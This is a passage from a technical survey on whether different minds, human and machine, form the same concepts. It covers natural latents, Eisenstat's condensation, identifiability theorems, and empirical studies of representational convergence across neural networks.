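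*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of how well a coarse model explains a system. It used ten simulated systems, each with an accepted explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Observational and information-theoretic measures, including the information bottleneck, didn't reliably distinguish the accepted explanations from the broken ones. Only causal measures did, and only if they included a check that the variables left out of the explanation had no effect. The paper's own measure passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions.

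This is good evidence that predictive information isn't enough to validate a causal explanation. But the researchers wrote the maps between levels by hand, so the experiment doesn't address the danger of searching through very powerful maps. A test of validity also provides no way to choose between two valid explanations.

One could fix the target and take the coarsest variable that preserves every effect on it. This variable is unique for a given target, but minds with different targets get different variables. A doctor concerned with an outcome that depends on LDL + HDL needs the total, a doctor concerned with an outcome that depends on LDL − HDL needs the difference, and a doctor who treats both conditions needs both levels. Minds with different ways of acting may also disagree, like the two countries with different diets. So even if every capable agent has to learn a causal model, as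 some theorems suggest, they may not all coarsen it in the same way.

Natural latents have an advantage here because, once the observables are fixed, two exact natural latents always determine each other, so no choice of map can match them to an arbitrary algorithm. The advantage disappears if we can re-encode the observables, because a change of variables can remove all the information they share, as it did for the chain of magnets. Wentworth relies on the local structure of physics to exclude such changes, much as interpretability researchers rely on linear maps. Neural networks have no equally obvious notion of locality, and it is not clear that neurons, layers or directions in activation space are the right substitute.

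A variable is a stronger candidate for being privileged if it can be inferred from many separate parts of the system and if setting it has the same distant effects however it is set. The temperature of a room meets both conditions once the air has mixed. Total cholesterol fails the second condition when LDL and HDL have opposite effects, even if it can be inferred perfectly from a blood sample from either arm.

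## The guarantee that one mind's concepts translate into another's

A concept that people can infer from any part of a system, like the temperature of a room, meets most of the conditions for translating from one mind to another. Wentworth and Lorell make this claim exact in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X and Y. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values of X and Y, and each contains a latent that mediates between X and Y, Λ_A in Alice's model and Λ_B in Bob's. By the translation theorem, Alice can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, without knowing which mediator Bob chose, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

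X and Y needn't be everything the agents observe, and the two can disagree about the rest of the world.

One direction follows from the result that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The natural latent Λ_A is redundant and Bob's latent Λ_B is a mediator, so Λ_B determines Λ_A.

For the other direction, we assume Alice has the guarantee. X is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows X learns nothing more about it from Y. Bob's latent could therefore be X, and the guarantee must cover that case, so Λ_A must be a function of X. Bob's latent could also be Y, so Λ_A must be a function of Y too. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition. We assumed at the start that Λ_A is a mediator, so it is a natural latent. Without that assumption, a constant would also satisfy the guarantee, because a constant is a function of anything.

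Both directions still hold approximately when there are small errors. If no exact mediator leaves more than ε bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, then the redundancy error of Λ_A is at most ε, because X and Y are exact mediators. Conversely, if the redundancy error is ε, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, plus Bob's mediation error. An earlier version of the argument, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024), showed only that Alice could compute her latent from Bob's plus some independent noise. Lorell's computer-checked proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) makes it easier to justify leaving the noise out, although the proof's constant is still large.

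### A shared bit and two private coins

Suppose X consists of a fair bit S and a private coin C, and Y consists of the same bit S and another private coin D. S is a natural latent, since it appears in both observables and is all they share. The pair (S, C) is also a mediator, but nobody can infer C from Y, so it isn't natural.

| Bob's latent | Can he compute S? | Can he compute (S, C)? |
|---|---|---|
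| S | Yes | No |
| X, which is (S, C) | Yes | Yes |
| Y, which is (S, D) | Yes | No |
| C, and whether S equals C | Yes | Yes |
| All three bits | Yes | Yes |

If Alice uses S, Bob can always compute her latent. In the fourth row, neither of his two variables looks like S, but he can compute S from them together. If Alice uses (S, C), whether Bob can compute her latent depends on luck. Bob can't use D alone, because D doesn't explain why X and Y always contain the same S.

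Now suppose noise replaces the copy of S in Y with a fresh coin toss one time in a hundred. As with the playing cards, no variable is exactly shared any more, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. The approximate guarantee still does. If Alice's latent is the copy of S in X, any exact mediator Bob uses leaves at most 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to find concepts that will outlast their theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything those parts have in common, then a natural latent in the old theory is a function of the latents in the new one. Temperature is a plausible case, since physicists kept it when they stopped believing that heat was a fluid. But the theorem assumes that both theories make the same predictions, and a new theory is usually interesting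 because some of its predictions are different.

### Agents who almost agree

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that two agents can have latents that don't nearly determine each other, even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is small. This matters because no two real agents make identical predictions.

Let X be a message of a million random bits sent through a cable, and let Y be what comes out the other end. Y is a copy of X if the cable works, and a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

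For Alice, X is a natural latent that mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with no redundancy error and a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by the entire million-bit message, which Alice's contains and Bob's omits. With a message of n bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the errors are about n/2ᵏ bits, the divergence is about k bits, and the latents differ by n bits. So n can be exponentially larger than k while the errors stay small.

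Alice and Bob may not really be close, though, since each is almost certain of what the other thinks almost impossible. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the two distributions are intuitively very different, but they want to keep this measure of closeness because it fits the rest of their theory and the link to thermodynamics they hope to build. One commenter thought the result was right, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, however many bits it would take to describe a brain. Commenters also doubted that two agents trained on slightly different data would disagree like this.

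The disagreement wouldn't last long either, if the cable stays as it is. Once Bob has seen one message arrive intact, his odds that the cable works are about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰ to one. The counterexample therefore threatens translation mainly in situations that neither agent has yet observed, which are the ones where people would most want to know what an AI system means.

Wentworth and Lorell considered requiring one particular natural latent, built by redrawing each observable given the others. In the example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the message. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction, but they called the bound mediocre, and it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

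*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) shows that if a latent is natural for a mixture of distributions, and stays natural when the weights in the mixture change, then it is natural for each distribution separately. The post gives the example of a firm that averages several models of share prices, including one from an intern who generated random numbers. "Market conditions" can stay a natural latent under every weighting only if every model takes market conditions into account, so the firm would have to exclude the intern's model.

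For the cable, this requirement excludes both of the original latents. With equal weights, the constant's mediation error and X's redundancy error are each about 500,000 bits. But a third latent, "the message if Y matches X, and otherwise a blank", meets the requirement. Whatever the weights, its mediation error is negligible and its redundancy error is at most one bit, which is the uncertainty about whether the cable works. Alice and Bob could both use this latent and mean the same thing by it, although Alice would expect a message and Bob a blank. At least in this example, translation fails because each agent picked a latent whose errors are small only under the hypothesis that agent thinks likely.

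### Dividing up the world

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X and Y are. They can encode each observable however they like, since neither mediation nor redundancy depends on the labels, but they can't move information between the two. In the coin example, suppose Bob lists S only once, so that his observables are (S, C) and D. He still makes the same predictions as Alice about all three bits, but his observables are independent, so a constant mediates between them, and S can't be computed from a constant.

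Lang, Jenner and Chan's objection about the centre of mass is a physical version of this. Suppose two particles of equal mass have normally distributed positions with the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. The positions share 0.737 bits of information, but the centre of mass and the separation, which describe the same particles, share none.

Besides appealing to the local structure of physics, Wentworth argued that an agent's senses don't normally deliver variables that mix distant patches of spacetime. The reviewers weren't convinced, and pointed out that many small changes of variable in overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that involves the whole system.

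Wentworth's answer is probably good enough for two well-separated regions, especially since the theorem needs only one pair of observables in common. It helps much less with subjects such as law or arithmetic, which have no obvious measure of distance.

### What Bob has and what he can use

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information needed to compute Alice's concept, but not that Bob has formed the concept. When Bob's latent is X, he has recorded the first observable in full, and Alice's concept is a function of that record. A disk storing the same record would also satisfy the theorem, but we wouldn't say that the disk had formed the concept.

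Even when the function exists, computing it may be infeasible, as in Lang, Jenner and Chan's example of the scrambled message. Suppose S is a string of a thousand bits, and Bob keeps only a version of it scrambled by a one-way permutation. Bob's latent mediates and is redundant, so it is a natural latent. S is a function of Bob's latent, but in practice Alice can't recover S from it.

As a partial answer, suppose Bob's model can generate examples of Y from his latent. Redundancy lets Alice compute her own latent from one of these examples. By the translation theorem, every Y that is possible given Λ_B leads to the same value of Λ_A, so any example will do. Translation is therefore easy if Bob can easily generate observables and Alice can easily interpret them.

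This argument does not apply to Bob's scrambled string, because he would have to unscramble it to generate Y. He could still use it to judge a Y that somebody showed him, by scrambling the string inside that Y and comparing the two scrambled strings. The cryptographic objection is therefore strongest against models that can recognise things but not produce them.

### Do minds use natural latents?

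The theorem assumes that Alice already has a natural latent. It doesn't imply that any mind has one, or that one exists. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* said it is an open question which environments and agents lead to many natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect minds to use natural latents, and present both as intuitions. The first is that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. This is clearly right in the coin example, where a system that sees X, has to predict Y and can store only one bit should store S. But the argument is much weaker when no exact natural latent exists. For the noisy pair of bits, a system that compresses X and one that compresses Y end up with different bits.

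The second is that a natural latent is the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should track it. This argument is also incomplete, because the system may need information that only one input carries. A driver, for example, can't ignore a cyclist who appears in only one mirror.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* describes Alice and Bob watching an elephant in a room through two different cameras. It reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about sharing, that an AI's version of any shared concept contains something ours lacks and is also missing something ours contains. This conclusion fits agents with different sensors, but in the translation theorem both agents model both camera feeds. Noise still matters in the theorem, because Alice can't have an exact guarantee without an exact natural latent.

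### Restricting the rivals instead

Since at least 1950, statisticians have studied when a model's predictions determine its latents, which they call identifiability. An identifiability theorem usually restricts both agents to one family of models and shows that any two models in the family with the same predictions have the same latents, up to a stated kind of relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell instead restrict Alice's latent and let Bob use any mediator.

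Take the noisy pair of bits, and suppose both agents assume that X and Y are noisy copies of a hidden fair bit. If the copies have error rates a and b, the data determine only that

(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.8

Alice can attribute all the noise to Y, and Bob can give each copy a 5.3% error rate. If we add a third noisy copy, Z, and every pair of copies disagrees 10% of the time, the three disagreement rates give three equations. Their only solution is a 5.3% error rate for each copy (apart from swapping the hidden labels 0 and 1).

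Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes proved a general version in 2009, using a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. They assumed that the number of hidden classes is known, that three views are independent given the class, and that in each view no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others. Under these assumptions, the three views identify the classes up to relabelling.

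The hidden bit is far from being a natural latent, since one copy leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem still applies because it excludes rival latents with more than two values. Without that restriction, Bob could use the pair (X, Y) as his latent, which mediates among all three copies but leaves 0.127 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. The conclusion is also different. Alice and Bob would agree on how noisy each copy is, but neither would know the hidden bit's value on a particular occasion.

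Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from mixed signals, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone doesn't identify the sources if the mixing can be non-linear. Even when the mixing is linear, independence doesn't identify Gaussian sources. If two independent Gaussian sources have the same variance, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent.

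Data from changing conditions can rule out the rotated variables. If the first source's variance rises to four times the second's, the rotated variables have a correlation of 0.6, so they are no longer independent. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a result of this kind for non-linear mixing. They assumed that the mixing loses no information and that, within each condition, the sources are independent and have distributions from an exponential family. With n sources described by k features each, nk + 1 sufficiently varied conditions identify the features up to a linear map, and further assumptions identify the individual sources. The result covers only alternative models that share all these assumptions about how the data arise.

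In 2021, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues came closest to the setting of natural latents. They studied learners that compare two altered versions of an image, which have the same content but can differ in style, such as brightness. They assumed that one smooth, invertible process makes images from content and style, and that every aspect of style changes at least some of the time. Under these assumptions, a learner that makes its representations of the two versions match, while keeping representations as varied as possible across images, recovers the content up to an invertible relabelling.

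Content meets the redundancy condition exactly, but it needn't mediate between the two versions. If the alterations are slight, one version's brightness still helps predict the other's even when we know the content. So the theorem identifies the largest exactly redundant variable, in Gács and Körner's sense, which may not explain everything the two versions share. The theorem applies to rivals that learn in this way and have the right number of dimensions, not to every possible mediator.

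### Networks with the same last layer

Some of these theorems apply to language models. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma studied networks whose predictions have the form

P(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x)

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next word. The network turns x into a list of m numbers, f(x), and has another list, g(y), for each word. If we compare a word y with a reference word y₀, the factor Z(x) cancels:

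log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

For a second network that makes the same predictions, the left-hand side is the same, and the right-hand side has that network's own f′ and g′. If there are m words for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we can solve the m resulting linear equations for f(x) in terms of f′(x). The two networks' representations are therefore the same up to multiplication by a matrix.

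This is a strong conclusion from a very short proof, but it applies only to models with the same kind of last layer, and doesn't cover the layers before it. It also requires the models' predictions to be exactly equal. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that for models of this kind, a small Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, so identifiability has a version of the tiny-mixtures problem too. They also defined a different distance between predictions, under which models with close predictions do have similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell had considered changing the measure in this way but were reluctant to.

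*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tries to connect f(x) with human-style concepts. Its theorem assumes that hidden concepts z generate the text, that the next words are varied enough for the argument above, and that the context nearly determines the concepts, so that H(z | x) is close to zero. Then f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts given the context. The last assumption resembles redundancy, except that the next word needn't also reveal the concept. The theorem also assumes that there is a true set of concepts behind the text, which is a large part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to establish.

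Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that, unlike the earlier results, depends on how networks learn. It covers deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, trained by stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual training method, which makes small corrections based on random samples of the data. Two such networks with different widths and depths, trained on different data, learn the same representation up to a rotation in every pair of layers. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't agree in this way, so good predictions alone wouldn't produce the agreement. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the agreement. If real networks are at all like these linear ones, some of their agreement may come from a common training method instead of from the world.

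### Agents that have to cope with change

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model. They showed that one can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

For example, suppose an agent bets on the value of Y in the noisy pair of bits without seeing either bit. We tell it that somebody will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9q, so a good agent switches its bet from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.556. If X doesn't cause Y, the chance is 0.5q, so the agent never has a reason to switch. We can therefore infer the causal effect of X on Y from the switching point.

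With enough changes of this kind, one can recover the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the agent's payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately right. Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision doesn't influence those variables, and that no single decision is best whatever happens. In 2025 they and two colleagues proved a related theorem, that one can extract a predictive model of the environment from the choices of an agent that can achieve long sequences of goals.

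Unlike the identifiability results, these theorems cover agents of any internal design. But the variables are given in the problem, and the theorems don't show how an agent groups them, for example whether it thinks in terms of total cholesterol. "Learned" also means only that an outsider could work out the model from the agent's behaviour. The agent might not store it in any recognisable form.

### Condensation

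Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is the closest rival to natural latents. Abram Demski introduces it in *Condensation* (2025) by contrasting it with Shannon's theory of coding, in which we have to encode everything. In condensation, we store information about many observables in separate packets without knowing which observables we'll need later. Each packet has a label that lists the observables it helps to reconstruct, and to recover an observable we must open every packet that lists it. The score for a set of observables is the total number of bits in the packets we must open, counting only what each packet adds to those with larger labels. The score can't be less than the entropy of the set. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set.

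For the shared bit and private coins, we put S in a packet for both observables, C in a packet for X, and D in a packet for Y. Recovering X or Y alone takes two bits, and recovering both takes three, so the condensation is perfect. If we put all three bits in one packet, we would have to read three bits to recover X alone. If we used separate packets for X and Y, we would have to read four bits to recover both.

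The theory also handles nested structure. Suppose four observables all contain a bit G, the first two also share a bit U, and the last two share a bit V. No natural latent exists for all four, because a mediator has to include U and V, which not every observable reveals. Condensation stores G in a packet for all four and gives U and V a packet each. In *A summary of condensation* (2026), Gillen and Chiang use a more realistic example, with 36 points in a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A near-perfect condensation is possible when any single point reveals roughly where its cluster is.

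In a perfect condensation, anyone can work out a packet from any one of the observables on its label, which is redundancy again. If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations, each can compute the other's bundle for a given label from their own. A bundle is the packet with that label together with all packets whose labels include everything on it and more. The individual packets needn't match. For example, Alice might store U, while Bob stores whether U equals G. His packet alone gives no information about hers, but each of them can compute the other's packet if they also have G.

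In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat calls the general version the objectivity theorem. When the scores are imperfect, information leaks into neighbouring packets. Bob may then use a somewhat larger bundle, and the theorem bounds his remaining uncertainty about Alice's.

Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent gives a condensation, with up to twice the error. Conversely, for any subset of the observables, the packets that contribute to more than one of them together form a natural latent in the weaker 2023 sense, which requires only that the latent can still be recovered when any one observable is removed. This latent meets the stronger condition if the subset has almost no structure below the level of the whole subset. They also derive the agreement between two natural latents as a special case of agreement between condensations.

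One version of condensation measures program length instead of entropy. *Condensation and relevance* explains that a latent for a coin's bias has no benefit in this version, because writing down a single toss takes a whole bit even if the chance of heads is 0.99999. The latent does help in the entropy version, where one toss of that coin has an entropy of only 0.00018 bits. Grouping tosses into long runs solves the problem, as it did for natural latents, but somebody has to choose the grouping.

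Kirchner sums up Eisenstat's claim in *Elementary condensation* (2026) as roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. "Well enough" means that both agents need good scores, whereas the translation theorem only requires Alice's latent to be special. Suppose Bob uses X as his latent for the coins, so that his shared packet contains both S and C. He then has to read three bits to recover Y, when two would do, so the agreement theorem for perfect condensations doesn't apply to him, but the translation theorem does.

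Condensation also takes the observables and their probabilities as given, and it ignores how much computation is needed. But it better explains why an agent would sort its knowledge into packets like these. The agent can't predict which questions it will face, and it has to answer them efficiently. This doesn't yet prove that brains or neural networks sort their knowledge this way.

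## Evidence that different minds form the same concepts

The theorems about translation and condensation assume that two agents predict the same observables and organise their knowledge well. Whether real minds do this is an empirical question. The identifiability theorems come closest to answering it, but only for networks that satisfy their assumptions.

The four subclaims of universality make different predictions, so no single measurement could settle them all.

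| Subclaim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Minds learn subsets of the same abstractions | Separately trained networks share most of the features that affect their predictions | Equally good networks rely on features that nobody can compute from one another |
| 1b. The set is roughly discrete | Repeated training runs produce the same separate features | Each run produces a different blend of the same information |
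| 1c. General-purpose minds can learn all of them | A network learns an unfamiliar concept from a few examples and can use it in any task | The new concept stays tied to the task in which the network met it |
| 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class | Models agree with people even when their training data doesn't come from people | The agreement disappears without human data |

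Most of the existing evidence concerns 1a, and much of what researchers cite for 1d has a serious confound.

### From matching neurons to the platonic representation hypothesis

In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, then looked for neurons in different copies that responded to the same images. Some neurons closely matched neurons in the other copies, and others had no match. Sometimes a group of neurons in one copy matched a group in another even though the individual neurons didn't match.

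Later measures therefore compared whole layers. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each network, it measures how similar the internal states are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two resulting tables. A score of 1 means that one representation is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. In a test on ten networks of the same design, CKA matched layers to their counterparts in another network about 99% of the time.

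Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues drew much of this work together in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on many tasks resembled one another most. To compare vision models with language models, the researchers used pictures paired with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

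The highest scores were around 0.16, so the two lists shared an average of 1.6 items out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share about 0.1 items. The agreement is therefore real, but most of each model's neighbours differ from the other's. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### Correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common, which weakens the evidence for the trend.

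One reason is width, the number of coordinates in a layer. If two networks produce independent random noise with d equally variable coordinates for each of n inputs, their expected CKA is roughly

d / (n + d)

The model pairs in the study had between 0.19 and 8 coordinates per input. At those two extremes, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.89 for pure noise. Coordinates in real networks are correlated, which lowers the baseline. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

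To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recomputed the best match each time. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero and rescaled the rest, keeping a perfect score at 1. If that threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour-list overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Their statement that the global convergence "largely disappears" is a little strong, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend. Their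 language models also date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that the comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they connected all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that the two networks' trees shared. This overlap also remained after the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. But the measure is partly local, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore as local as the neighbour lists.

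You et al. then gave a shared link less weight when the networks disagreed about its length after adjusting for overall scale. As they made this penalty stricter, agreement fell and the trend flattened. But even their "moderate" setting removes about 63% of a link's weight for a 1% difference in length, and their strictest setting does the same for a 0.01% difference. The flattening therefore rules out very precise agreement about distances. It is weaker evidence against rough agreement, because their most tolerant setting keeps half the weight even when one length is double the other.

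*Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 comparison of language models, found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data.

An untrained network transforms its input at random, which tends to preserve which inputs resemble each other. Two untrained networks can therefore agree because both still reflect the raw text. Comparing against shuffled pairs doesn't correct for this, because shuffling also destroys any agreement that comes from the inputs. A claim about what networks learn therefore also needs an untrained network as a baseline. But a fall in similarity doesn't show that the learned parts disagree, because training could replace one source of agreement with another.

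*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they used different criteria. It proposes stating a criterion for convergence in advance, then estimating the probability that two independent training runs meet it under various learning conditions. If the probability stays low however the training is changed, something prevents that kind of convergence. This is a better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis than whether an average score rises, because the hypothesis predicts reliable convergence.

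### Translating without a dictionary

Similarity scores require giving both networks the same inputs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues used a method that doesn't have this requirement. They studied models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained a translator between two models using embeddings of different passages, with no pairs to show which embedding corresponded to which. The translator's outputs had to look like the other model's embeddings, and an embedding translated there and back had to end up near where it started.

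The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the ones the other model produced (1 means they point in the same direction). In the best cases, the method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings. It can only work if the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape, so this is stronger evidence than a modest overlap between neighbour lists. But the models had all learned from human text, and the passages for both sets came from the same collection.

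### Do networks share individual features?

Claim 1b requires more than similar overall shapes, because two networks can have the same shape even if there is no preferred way to divide it into separate concepts.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same text in all five. But networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers now usually look for features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a model's internal state from a few features in a long list. In 2025 Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues learned a single list of features for several vision models at once and found common features that ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects, though training on all the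 models together favours features they share.

Sparse autoencoders are also unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained them repeatedly on a single language model, changing only the random seed. When each run learned about 131,000 features, only 30% of them were shared across runs. If the model had a discrete set of concepts and the method could find them, the runs should have agreed much better. This result counts against either 1b or sparse autoencoders, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

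Small networks allow a more exact comparison. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on group composition, such as working out the combined effect of two ways of shuffling five objects. The simplest example of a group is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, a network can represent the number a as a rotation by

2πka / 113

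for any whole number k from 1 to 56. Adding two numbers then means combining two rotations. Chughtai and his colleagues concluded that their networks all used the same general method, built on mathematical objects that play the part of these rotations. But networks with different random seeds chose different objects and learned them in different orders, even with the same architecture and data.

This result fits 1a and 1b quite well, though people often cite it against universality, because each network's solution came from the same discrete set. Any one of the clock rotations also determines *a* exactly, since 113 is prime, so all the solutions are equivalent under the theory of natural latents, which concerns only information. Their encodings differ, however, and an interpretability researcher has to read the encoding.

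Later work disputed the method. Dashiell Stander and colleagues found that similar networks relied on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts had missed some of the structure, and combined them. Their description was precise enough to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. For addition on a clock face, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that solutions previously thought to be different are versions of one abstract algorithm. So the case for universality in these tasks has strengthened since 2023, but only at a more abstract level of description.

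Moving to more abstract descriptions until everything matches is risky. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even one small network trained on logic gates has many valid computational explanations. Training to a lower error might reduce their number but probably wouldn't solve the problem. Adding noise during training reduced the number of candidate circuits found by one of the paper's two search methods, but increased the total number of interpretations. If one network has many valid explanations, two networks can easily have one in common, so a shared explanation is weak evidence that they form the same concepts unless the alternatives are also ruled out.

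### Comparisons with people and brains

Psychologists compare concepts between people and machines by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Changde Du and colleagues reported in 2025 on 4.7 million such judgements, covering 1,854 objects, from language models and models that also process images. They summarised the answers with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret and similar to those behind human judgements.

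Also in 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues applied a similar method to the internal states of image classifiers. The networks' dimensions mainly reflected visual properties, such as colour and texture, while the human dimensions mainly reflected meaning. Both people and the networks can tell a dog from a chair, but they seem to rely on different similarities. The models in Du's study were trained on enormous amounts of human writing about the same objects, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

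Brain recordings let researchers compare minds without relying on verbal answers. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner found that, as 1a and 1d predict, the dimensions many vision networks share are the ones that best match activity in the human visual cortex, while dimensions peculiar to one network match it poorly. But brain comparisons usually involve fitting a flexible statistical model to predict the recordings from a network's many coordinates. Gröger and colleagues point out that this can inflate the measured similarity and may fail to identify which networks are really brain-like.

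Convolutional networks trained entirely on synthetic images to estimate a few spatial properties of objects match neural recordings about as well as networks trained on natural images. One explanation is that a network that learns to estimate some properties also represents others that vary in its training images, so different tasks could lead to similar representations.

### Is it the world or the data?

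Almost all the models in these studies learned from text people wrote and photographs people took. Their agreement might reflect either the structure of the world or what people notice, photograph and have words for.

Comparing a vision model with a language model only partly avoids this. Some of the vision models in Huh's and Gröger's comparisons learned from captions. Others learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, which came from an English dictionary database, so the labels already contained human concepts. Models trained without labels or captions still learn from scenes that people chose to photograph.

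*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that large models cannot be trained on completely independent data. In support of its findings, it cites agreement between vision and language models, and between models trained on very different image collections. These comparisons rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models saw the same files. But separate collections can still reflect the same human habits, and the paper notes that distinguishing the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure remains an open question.

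In an artificial world, a researcher can control both. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used the positions of 5,075 real cities as the world. The data came from seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or stating whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another. The networks received only code numbers for the cities and the answers, never the coordinates.

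Networks trained on a single task developed very different internal maps. Networks that learned distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, while those that learned angles arranged them on a surface. Similarity varied a lot even between networks trained on the same task from different seeds. When each network learned two or three tasks, the maps became much more alike. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common.

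This supports an explanation that Huh and colleagues suggested, that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. It also shows that a shared world can make networks converge even when their training questions differ. The single-task networks also did their own tasks well, so good performance alone didn't produce the agreement. But all of Park's networks had the same architecture and used the same code numbers, and all the tasks were about geometry.

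Park also tested something close to claim 1c. He added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and continued training a network that could already do all seven tasks. The network could use the new cities in every task if the new examples concerned angles, but only for distances if they concerned distances. When he trained on several tasks at once, some of them made it harder to fit the new cities into the existing map. So a network can have a good shared representation and still fail to add a new item to it, whereas a human who learned where a new city was could answer all seven kinds of question.

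Models of molecules provide evidence from outside human language and photography. In late 2025, Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues compared nearly sixty scientific models that represent matter as strings of symbols, graphs or three-dimensional structures. The better models had similar representations of materials that resembled their training data. For very different structures, nearly all the models' representations contained little information. It looks as though physics caused the models to converge within the range of their data, and that they failed to generalise outside it. Human choices still shaped the data, because people selected the molecules and wrote the programs that produced much of it.

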